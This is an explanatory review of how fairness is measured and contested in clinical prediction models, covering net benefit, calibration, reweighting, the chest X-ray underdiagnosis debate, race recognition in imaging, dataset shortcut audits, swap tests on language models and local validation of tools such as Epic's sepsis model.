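A developer can meet an equality requirement by making a model worse for the group it serves better, which critics call levelling down. Suppose the example model's developer closes the gap in sensitivity by cancelling one in four of the older patients' flags at random. Sensitivity is then 60% in both groups. No younger patient benefits, and the model misses 80 older patients with the outcome instead of 40. The older group's net benefit drops from 0.133 to 0.100, which is less than the 0.111 from flagging everybody, so these patients would be better off without the model.

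Lowering the threshold for younger patients, the alternative described earlier, cuts their net benefit from 0.022 to 0.008, because the ten extra cases detected do not outweigh the 215 extra false positives.

Pfohl and colleagues measured this kind of loss in insurance records of 5.8 million US patients aged 40 to 75. Their models estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease. Under US guidelines, doctors use this risk to decide whom to offer statins, with thresholds at 7.5% and 20%. The researchers trained one model normally and others with a penalty for departing from equalised odds across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

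In the ordinary model, error rates followed incidence. Black patients had the highest incidence of the racial and ethnic groups (13.6%), and also the highest sensitivity and false-positive rate. Asian patients had the lowest values for all three, with an incidence of 8.3%. Strengthening the penalty closed the gaps in error rates but lowered AUROC in every group. Under the strongest penalties, the model predicted a risk close to the average for most people, and net benefit fell clearly in every group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it, but this also brought back the gaps in error rates. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat in every group.

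The team also tried training a separate model for each subgroup, penalising differences in AUROC, and optimising for the worst-served group. After they adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients.

These results have two weaknesses. About 82% of the patients left the records, started a statin or died before their ten-year outcome was known, so the team had to reweight the remaining patients to represent them. The experiment also measures how much net benefit is lost by equalizing error rates, which will not persuade someone who doubts that net benefit is the right measure.

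The pooled cohort equations, the risk formulas published with the US guidelines, show the same conflict. Researchers refitted them on 25,619 people from six long-running US studies, once without constraints, once with recalibration for each group and once with a penalty for unequal error rates. The penalty barely changed AUROC (0.822 against 0.827) but made the predicted risks much less accurate. A predicted risk of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4%, and a predicted risk of 20% to a real risk of about 44%. A doctor following the guidelines with this model would offer statins to some people too early and intensive treatment to others far too late.

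Recalibrating for each group brought the predicted risks close to the true risks at 7.5%, but the gaps in missed cases widened. At 20%, recalibration appeared to make the estimates worse for Black men. The model had overestimated their risk by 3 percentage points and now underestimated it by 7. Both figures are very uncertain because the researchers had only 2,562 people across all four groups to recalibrate with.

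### Comparing benefit between groups

Ordinary net benefit works for choosing between policies within a group but not for comparing how well off two groups are. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more disease suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add a term for prevalence:

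subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)).

Here π is the group's prevalence and λ is the treatment's relative risk reduction, the fraction of outcomes it prevents. A score of 1 means the outcome no longer burdens the group, and a score of 0 means everyone has the outcome and nobody gets treatment.

With nobody treated, the younger group in the running example scores 0.950 and the older group 0.800. If treatment prevents half of the outcomes (λ = 0.5), using the model raises these scores to 0.961 and 0.867, which narrows the gap from 0.150 to 0.094. Treating all of the older patients and none of the younger ones would also leave a gap of 0.094, so whether a model reduces inequality depends on what the hospital would have done without it.

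Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research study. One model estimated the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people. The threshold for referral to a diet and exercise programme was a risk of 15%. The programme prevents 58% of cases. The table gives scores per 10,000 people.

| | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
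| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped most where diabetes was most common, and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity as a predictor underestimated risk in Asian people, so it gave them 32 points less.

The team also calculated that referring a random 5% of people would narrow the gap between White and Asian people by 25 points, but only by giving both groups more unnecessary than useful treatment. Anyone who looked only at the gap would prefer this policy to doing nothing. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend raising the score of the worst-off group, which random referral does not do.

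Their second model selected people for lung cancer scans at a six-year risk of 1.5%. The gains were tiny because few people had the disease and the researchers assumed that screening prevents only 20% of lung cancer deaths. The most deprived fifth of the population gained 5 points per 10,000, more than any other fifth, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 42 to 38. Both studies tested the models on the population that supplied the training data, with a statistical correction for overfitting. Only 2.1% of the diabetes group were Asian and 1.6% Black.

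Few other fairness measures take account of what happens to patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026; earlier version, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, 2025) reviews 63 measures that researchers had proposed or used for clinical models in 42 papers. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility.

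In the earlier version, Matos and colleagues advise against using equalised odds as a single measure because it mixes two kinds of error, but they see some use in reporting gaps in sensitivity and in the false-positive rate side by side. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups and drawing a calibration plot for each. They consider subgroup net benefit promising but think it needs more testing. Van Calster, Collins and Riley, who are among the review's authors, had already recommended calibration plots and net benefit for prediction models in general, so the review is not an independent assessment of these methods.

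Matos and colleagues would require a minimum acceptable performance in every group rather than equal performance across groups. They add that a group that benefits less than others may still have a grievance, and may be the first to suffer when a model's performance declines after deployment.

### What calibration and net benefit can miss

A model can be calibrated in a group and still leave out information that would help patients in that group, such as a blood test that predicts the outcome well. The crude model described earlier, which gives every younger patient a risk of 5%, is perfectly calibrated but flags none of them. Its net benefit in that group is zero, the same as having no model, so it would pass a test that checks only for harm. Requiring a gain in each group would rule out this model, but would still allow one that helps a little and could help much more.

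The room for improvement can be estimated by comparing the model's gain with that of a perfect model. In the running example, perfect predictions would add 0.050 for younger patients and 0.089 for older ones. The model achieves 44% of the possible gain in the younger group and 25% in the older. By this measure, the older patients are further from the best possible care, although the model detects more of their cases. No real model predicts perfectly, and how close a model can get may differ between the groups.

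Net benefit also depends on the threshold, and Hoessly warns that the figure is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of a particular treatment. The equal gain of 0.022 in the example holds only at 10%. If the hospital flags the same patients, but a critic thinks unnecessary treatment is more harmful and sets the threshold at 20%, the model adds 0.013 for younger patients and 0.100 for older ones. A critic who prefers 5% would find a gain of 0.026 for younger patients and a loss of 0.011 for older ones, who would do better if the hospital flagged them all. A hospital can recalculate net benefit over the range of thresholds its clinicians would accept to see whether the model still helps each group.

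Even with an agreed threshold, a true positive may be worth more in one group than in another because the treatment works better there. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, and a 3% threshold for cholesterol-lowering treatment. Compared with treating everybody, using SCORE2 raised net benefit by 0.00345 in women and lowered it by 0.00160 in men. With equal numbers of women and men, the average is a gain of 0.00092, which favours the model.

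But a meta-analysis of trials found that the treatment reduced risk by 28% in men and 15% in women for the same fall in cholesterol. Each unit of net benefit that men lose therefore counts 1.87 times as much as a unit that women gain. The model is still better overall, but it would not be if this ratio were above 2.16, which would happen if the treatment reduced women's risk by 12% instead of 15%. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to produce such a conflict and do not offer the result as clinical advice. They suspect that SCORE2 is miscalibrated in men, in which case recalibration should remove the loss.

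Supporters of net benefit disagree about how much weight to give such subgroup results. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg advise starting with the whole population and asking for compelling evidence before drawing separate conclusions for subgroups, whose data are often sparse. Wang and colleagues answer that the overall figure is unreliable when the gain is positive in some groups and negative in others. Their calculation needs only the gain in each group, the groups' sizes and a plausible range for the difference in treatment effect, so a hospital that already has subgroup results can check whether its overall conclusion would still hold.

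Another objection is that net benefit assumes staff always follow the model. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, also point out that it adds up gains and losses in proportion, with no allowance for patients who are especially keen to avoid a bad result. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and helps doctors decide whether to collect urine by catheter. In 2022, its developers replaced race with two other predictors, which significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others.

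Anderson and colleagues then mapped the decisions that follow a prediction, including catheterisation and antibiotics, and assigned a value to each possible outcome. The average value was 0.950 with both versions of the model. The difference between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant. They conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported changes in catheter recommendations cover only 292 children, too few to rule out a real improvement. They also based the values on the cost of care to insurers or families, which is a poor measure of a child's pain or lasting harm.

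### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

The argument for one threshold assumes that the hospital can treat everyone above it. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes decisions that balance benefit and harm for one patient from decisions that ration something scarce that all the patients want. An accurate risk serves the patient's interest when the decision is about balancing that patient's benefit and harm. But when places are scarce, giving one to a patient means denying it to another, and accurate risks are not enough to decide who should get it.

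For example, the lung screening model selects about 4.8% of people for a scan at the best threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else, assuming the health service could scan only 3% or 1% of people. With the 3% limit, the policies they considered efficient differed by 4.2 points per 10,000 in the score of the most deprived fifth, but by only 0.8 in the score of the whole population. With the 1% limit, the differences were 2.8 and 0.7. Favouring the most deprived people would lower the whole population's score only slightly in this case, but the calculation is not enough to decide whether the health service ought to do it.

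When places are scarce, the model's ranking of patients from different groups against each other also matters. Ordinary subgroup AUROC compares only patients within the same group. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a group-level AUROC in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. It compares each patient who had the outcome with each patient who did not, using every pair that includes at least one member of the group. They also calculated a similar measure from the timing of events, the concordance index, which is the probability that the patient whose event came first had the higher predicted risk.

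They applied both to PREVENT, a recent set of US equations for cardiovascular risk, using the health records of 166,088 people. Within groups, PREVENT ranked Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.781 and 0.777. The group-level AUROC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients, which suggests that the model worked less well for Hispanic patients. But the group-level concordance index was 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for non-Hispanic patients, which suggests the opposite. The two measures also gave conflicting results for Asian patients and for patients with public insurance.

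Wang, Hong and colleagues describe the two patterns as related but not identical, and present both as evidence of disparities that the ordinary measures miss. A hospital could not act on results that point in opposite directions. A group-level score can also be low when the risks are accurate. In the running example, an accurate model would often give a younger patient who later has the outcome a lower risk than an older patient who does not, and each such pair would lower the score. Wang, Hong and colleagues note that the measures do not capture calibration. A hospital that used them to ration places would therefore still need each group's calibration curve to know whether a low ranking reflected low risk or an underestimate.

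## The case for explaining a gap before judging it

The right response to a gap between subgroups depends on its cause. The model in the running example may miss more younger patients because their illness leaves fewer signs in the records, or because developers had data on too few of them. Staff may record the outcome wrongly more often for younger patients, or the model may rely on something irrelevant, such as the type of scanner. Collecting more records of young patients would make up for a shortage of data, but it would not correct wrongly recorded outcomes. On this view, testers should look for the cause of a gap before they call the model unfair.

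Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in detail in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Like supporters of net benefit, they assume that accurate predictions serve every group, which holds only if treatment is not scarce and benefits higher-risk patients more. They argue that even then, equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. Groups that live in different conditions differ in health, so a model can perform unequally on them even if the data are representative and the model is as good as it can be.

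### Why the best possible model performs unequally

The best possible model gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the predictors, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), or P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *G*) if it also uses the patient's group. More data would not improve it. Its sensitivity and other average performance measures still depend on which patients it is tested on, because some patients' outcomes are easier to predict than others'.

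The gap in the running example could arise even if the two age groups differed only in how many patients have a serious long-term illness.

| | Long-term illness | No long-term illness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients under 65 | 10% | 90% |
| Share of patients 65 and over | 60% | 40% |
| Prevalence of the outcome, at any age | 32% | 2% |
| Sensitivity of the model, at any age | 82.5% | 20% |

The model performs equally well on younger and older patients with the same illness status. But 36% of the younger patients with the outcome have no long-term illness, compared with 4% of the older ones, and the model misses most of these patients. Its sensitivity is therefore 60% in the younger group and 80% in the older group, as in the original table.

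The gaps to expect depend on how the groups differ. In some tasks the predictors help cause the outcome, as high blood pressure helps cause heart attacks. Groups may then differ in their predictor values (covariate shift), or an unrecorded cause may give them different risks at the same values (outcome shift). In other tasks the outcome causes the predictors, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. Groups may then differ in how common the disease is (label shift), or the disease may look different in each group (presentation shift). Pfohl and colleagues derived which properties the best possible model is guaranteed to have in each case.

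| Difference between groups | Calibrated by group, without group as a predictor | Calibrated by group, with group as a predictor | Equal error rates, without group as a predictor | Equal error rates, with group as a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
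| Mixtures | No | Yes | No | No |

Label shift, in which groups differ in how common a disease is but not in how it looks, is the only kind of shift that guarantees equal error rates. Under label shift, a model that uses only the signs of the disease flags the same share of ill patients in every group. Adding group as a predictor removes this guarantee, because the model then raises its estimates for the group with higher prevalence and flags more of its patients, both ill and healthy. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of a fault. Miscalibration in one group is stronger evidence, because the best model that uses group as a predictor would be calibrated in every group.

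The table relies on the assumption that the records represent the target population, which is false if some patients are more likely than others to enter the dataset. If entry depends only on the predictors or only on the group, the best model that uses the group remains calibrated on the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, patients with the same predicted risk still have the same actual risk in every group, but the prediction is wrong for all of them. If entry depends on the outcome together with the group or the predictors, patients with the same predicted risk may have different actual risks in different groups. Testers cannot detect this selection from the dataset itself, so they need to know how patients entered it.

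### Comparing groups after reweighting

To check whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each subgroup with a reweighted version of the whole population. Testers choose a control variable *V*, such as long-term illness, and weight every patient *i* by *w*ᵢ = P(*G* = *g* | *V*ᵢ), the probability that a patient with that value of *V* belongs to group *g*. The weighted population then has the same distribution of *V* as the group. The statistic is

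*T*_g = E[*m*(*R*, *Y*) | *G* = *g*] − *M*_g, with *M*_g = Σ *w*ᵢ *m*(*R*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *m* is a performance measure calculated from the predicted risk *R* and the outcome *Y*. In words, *T*_g is the group's performance minus the performance of a population weighted to resemble it. A value near zero means that differences in *V* can account for the gap.

In the example, 100 of the 700 patients with a long-term illness are under 65, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 1/7. Of the 1,300 others, 900 are under 65, so each gets a weight of 9/13. In the weighted population, 10% have a long-term illness, as in the younger group. The model's sensitivity is 76% in the unweighted population and 60% in both the weighted population and the younger group, so *T*_g is zero, and the difference in long-term illness accounts for the whole gap.

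Which variable to control for depends on the causal structure. It is the predictors under covariate shift and the outcome under label shift, but the outcome works only if the model doesn't use group membership. If the model is the best possible one that uses group membership, controlling for its predicted risk accounts for the gap under any of the structures.

A poor model can still have a *T*_g of zero. Suppose the developers left out a blood test that would find most cases in patients without a long-term illness. This would hurt younger patients most, but *T*_g would still be zero because, among patients without such an illness, the model does equally badly for younger and older people. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when testers control for the predictors under covariate shift, an arbitrarily poor model that ignores the group gets the same result as the best one. Controlling for predicted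 risk has a similar weakness, since a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can still pass. Testers therefore need separate evidence that the model fits each group well, for example from trying to build a better model for that group.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for each structure, and the results generally matched the theory. Adding the group as a predictor improved predictions in every structure except covariate shift, unless the other predictors already identified the group. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate often rose or fell together, so one improved while the other got worse, but net benefit improved. A tester who looked only at sensitivity could therefore have rejected a better model.

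They also used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the gaps generally remained after controlling for the other predictors. For income, the improvements were smaller and the other predictors explained more of the gaps. One group, recorded as "Other", had miscalibrated income predictions. Fitting a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding race and ethnicity to a shared model did not, possibly because the group had few records. The true causal structure of the census data is unknown, so only the simulations test whether the method identifies it correctly.

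Supporters of equal error rates can reply that an explained gap still harms the patients the model misses. Controlling for illness may also hide an injustice. If a group is sicker because it has had worse care, reweighting by illness removes the effect of that care from the comparison. The method helps a hospital choose a remedy, but the hospital must still decide which differences it will accept.

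### The dispute over missed disease on chest X-rays

This disagreement became public over the 2021 study that found models missed disease more often in women, younger patients, and Black and Hispanic patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study's design could not show whether the models were biased.

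They objected first that the groups differed in age and in how common disease was. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. With one threshold for everyone, differences like these can produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms in a group even if the signs of disease are the same in all groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had taken that combination as evidence of bias. It does show that random noise can't be the whole explanation, but a difference in prevalence still could be. Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern with a newer network and in other datasets, so the pattern itself is not in doubt.

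The second objection was about the labels. Suppose radiologists overlooked disease in 20 of 100 young women who had it, so that the dataset lists those 20 as healthy. A model that recognised disease in all 100 would appear to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that had learned to overlook the same 20 would appear perfect. The study split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any such errors were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that it was therefore contradictory to treat the measured gap as learned underdiagnosis. That reading requires correct test labels, but then the training labels were also correct and contained no underdiagnosis for the models to learn. This argument applies only to bias learned from wrong labels, and models can also miss more disease in a group for other reasons, such as a lack of training images.

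The labels contained errors. A computer program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its F1 score against radiologists' own annotations was only 0.76 for "no finding" in the Stanford data. The errors matter most in the small intersectional subgroups, where a few wrong labels can change the rate.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), a second letter to the same journal, called for attention to confounders, which are factors such as age that differ between groups and also affect the result. The 2021 research team replied to both letters jointly. Their original paper had defined bias as a difference in performance against or in favour of a subpopulation, so a gap counts as bias whatever its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues had anticipated this position. They did not suggest that the models were fair, and they accepted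 that the cause of a gap may not matter to a patient whose disease goes undetected. But they argued that when the labels are wrong, even the existence of a gap is uncertain.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested the first objection on the Stanford and Boston data. They set one threshold at which the model wrongly gave "no finding" to 20% of all images with disease. For Black patients the rate was about 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. These differences stayed largely the same when they tested each hospital's images with the model trained at the other hospital, which suggests that the make-up of the test patients caused them. They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The gap in "no finding" disappeared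 at Stanford and shrank greatly in Boston.

A second gap remained after resampling. The models detected fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients at both hospitals. At Stanford, the models also had a lower AUROC for this group, so moving the threshold would not fully correct the difference.

The critics' explanation therefore holds for much of the racial gap in "no finding", but not for every disease. Glocker and colleagues examined only race and sex, so their results don't show whether it also explains the larger gaps by age and in intersectional subgroups. Resampling relies on the recorded labels, so it cannot correct errors in them. A hospital also cannot resample its patients. If its Black patients are younger and healthier on average, a shared threshold will still miss more of their disease. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts would matter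 clinically even if the model ranks patients equally well in every group.

### Networks that can recognise a patient's race

One possible cause of these gaps is that models can infer a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On images from other hospitals, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. It was 0.81 for mammograms.

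The team could not find what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. Models still recognised race when they were trained on images from a single machine or hospital, given only one-ninth of the image, or given images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Performance was above chance even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels.

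Other kinds of data give mixed results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

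A model's predictions can therefore depend on race even when race is not a predictor. Pfohl and colleagues conclude from their theory that if the predictors identify the group almost perfectly, the best model predicts as if group were also a predictor. It will then be calibrated in each group, but its error rates may still differ between groups. Reweighting by the predictors also becomes difficult, because few patients in one group resemble those in another.

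Gichoya and colleagues warned of "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging", but added that the important issue is whether a network trained to detect disease uses racial information, not whether it can predict race. They tested this by replacing the final layer of a trained disease network with one trained to predict race, keeping the other layers fixed. The new layer predicted race well, and they took this as a sign that the network had learned racial cues and was likely to use them.

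Glocker and colleagues showed that this test is not enough. They applied it to four networks at Stanford: one trained to detect disease in all patients, one trained only on White patients, one trained on everyday photographs, and one with random weights. The table gives the AUROC for recognising each racial group.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
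| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed a medical image, so it could not have learned to extract race from one. A new layer could still combine its features to do so. Glocker and colleagues compare this method to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result would show that the network does not use race, but a positive result shows little about whether it does.

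The researchers then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped to predict disease, adding the race and sex labels might have improved disease detection, but performance hardly changed. Across patients, the main direction of variation in the network's internal features separated the sexes, the second separated ill from healthy patients, and the third and fourth mostly separated racial groups. Because these directions are independent, the network seemed to represent race and disease largely separately.

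They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but cautioned that their visual checks could miss weak links. Statistical tests did show some associations, including one between Black patients and the output for pleural effusion, the disease with the persistent gap. In a later study of a network trained on more than 800,000 X-rays, Glocker's team found significant differences by sex and race in disease-related features, according to a press release from the radiology society RSNA.

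An MIT team compared many models and found that those that predicted demographics more accurately also had larger gaps in diagnostic performance, Lab Manager reports. The team interpreted this as a sign that the models use demographics as a shortcut. The correlation fits that explanation but does not prove it, since another property of the models could increase both.

### Looking for shortcuts in the dataset

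A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of photographs from a cancer clinic, where staff often place a ruler beside a growing tumour. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer, and then fail on a patient's smartphone picture. In another case, a model produced 40% more false positives on skin that clinicians had marked with a pen.

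Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches for such features before anyone trains a model. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the researchers hope developers, healthcare organisations and regulators will use it. G-AUDIT extends the same institutions' earlier method for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), to text and tables.

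*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the year of a photograph. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the outcome, using the mutual information H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*A*). Here H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(*Y*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. Detectability measures how well a second model can recover the attribute from the images or records themselves. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, because a model can't exploit a useful attribute it can't detect.

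If patients from a cancer clinic are more likely to have cancer, the second model could also predict the clinic by detecting cancer. When the outcome causes the predictors, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for patients with and without the outcome. It keeps the patients together when the predictors cause the outcome, because separating them could create a false association.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, some malignant and some benign.

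| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image's year and dimensions posed the greatest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced it. Although the team had resized all the images to the same dimensions, the second model could still recover the original size. Comparing only demographic groups would not have tested for this.

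To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial marker to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the marker's relation to the disease in the test images. AUROC dropped by about 0.2 when the marker was as informative as the riskiest real attributes. This is a worst case, because the marker was perfectly detectable and its relation to the disease was completely reversed.

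In medical notes that researchers checked for stigmatising language, clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still harm particular groups by performing differently for them, because all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatrics patients were Black.

G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes, and an attribute with a high score is not necessarily a shortcut. In data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, ventilator use was highly detectable, but patients on ventilators are often sicker, so it may be a legitimate predictor of mortality. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts must decide which suspicious attributes are legitimate predictors. The tool also does not test trained models, so its results show which shortcuts to look for in them.

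### Swapping the demographic word

Testers can examine the influence of a demographic label more directly in language models. In a swap test, they give the model two descriptions of the same patient that differ only in a word such as "Black" or "White". If the answers differ systematically, the word must be the cause.

Testers can build the descriptions from real records. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) took 98 sentences from hospital notes and filled one slot in each with eight combinations of race and sex. It compared the probabilities the model gave to particular words within each sentence, so differences between sentences could not affect the result.

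Language models often give different answers to the same question, so testers also need to know how much answers vary by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends measuring this variation, reporting the smallest difference the test could detect, using several names for each group, and repeating the test for every configuration a hospital deploys. In its test of 24 model configurations on 50 clinician-written cases, severity ratings were equivalent across identities to within one point. No difference was significant after correction for all comparisons in the study, and the small differences within single models favoured Black patients. The models gave short answers to single questions, so longer conversations or free text might produce different results.

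Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used swap tests to study teams of language models that discuss a case before reaching a decision. They took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each in which the patient was White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of unstated race. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then exchanged responses over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested five models, each in four arrangements that set which copies received one another's answers.

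The main measure was triage urgency on a five-level scale. Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" changed the level in 574 of 7,200 comparisons. The Black version was rated more urgent in 462 of these and the White version in 112. Some changes were random, but chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction.

In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team's final decisions after discussion were still more urgent on average for Black patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. No arrangement was best for every model. Comparing the decisions with the urgency that hospital staff had assigned would not have revealed the difference, because the average error was almost the same for Black and White versions.

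Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because each decision looks reasonable until someone compares it with the decision for the other version. In a further run with two of the models, the copies also produced written explanations. The two versions received different final decisions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting racial words from its input, changed the gap little, by about 0.02 at most, because the earlier answers already contained the difference. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving each copy a different version of the patient reduced disagreement between copies that saw a Black patient and copies that saw a White one. The reduction was 67% to 94% when all five could read one another's answers. But removing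 race from the description at the start also guaranteed equal decisions, with little change in accuracy, and is much simpler where the rest of the text does not reveal race.

The differences are small, and the 20 results are not independent because they come from the same 120 cases at one hospital. Wang and colleagues report averages without significance tests and base their conclusions on the consistent direction of the differences. The results are also compatible with the audit of pain ratings, since average gaps of less than a tenth of a level would fall well within that audit's one-point margin if it were applied to the triage scale.

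A swap test can't show that a model is accurate. A model that misses the symptoms a disease usually causes in women can pass, because it gives the same wrong answer whether the note says "man" or "woman". The test also doesn't cover other signs of identity in real notes, such as dialect, insurance status or a doctor's choice of words. Testers can't apply it in the same way to an X-ray, because there is no single word for the patient's race to swap.

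A model that fails a swap test may be better than one that passes. The diabetes model described earlier would fail because it gives Asian people a higher risk than White people with otherwise identical records. The version without ethnicity would pass but underestimate Asian people's risk.

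## The case for testing at every hospital

Whichever measure testers choose, their result may not hold for patients they did not test. A model that is accurate for women at one hospital may be inaccurate for women at another because the patients are sicker, the equipment is different, or staff record diagnoses differently. Supporters of local validation conclude that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and retest it periodically.

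Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2023 paper describing the kidney-injury models, give three general reasons why nobody can validate a model once and for all.

Patient populations differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model in the study had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres.

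Measurements vary too. When 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether patients were using hormonal therapy, the share of "yes" answers ranged from about 0% to 20%. The clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. A model with this predictor would give similar patients different risk estimates depending on who had examined them.

Finally, patients and measurements change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Among 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. As with the kidney-injury models, AUROC did not reveal this growing overestimate.

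Van Calster and colleagues still want external validation, preferably at many sites, and a local test before a hospital adopts the model. Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation with local testing. They point out that many models use operational inputs, such as how a hospital delivers care, and should not be expected to work everywhere. They would question how a readmission model could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The usefulness of a prediction also depends on what staff do with it, which varies between teams.

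### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the records vendor Epic released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 for sepsis risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed it on data from three health organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

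Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to Malcom's article for the university's medical centre, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

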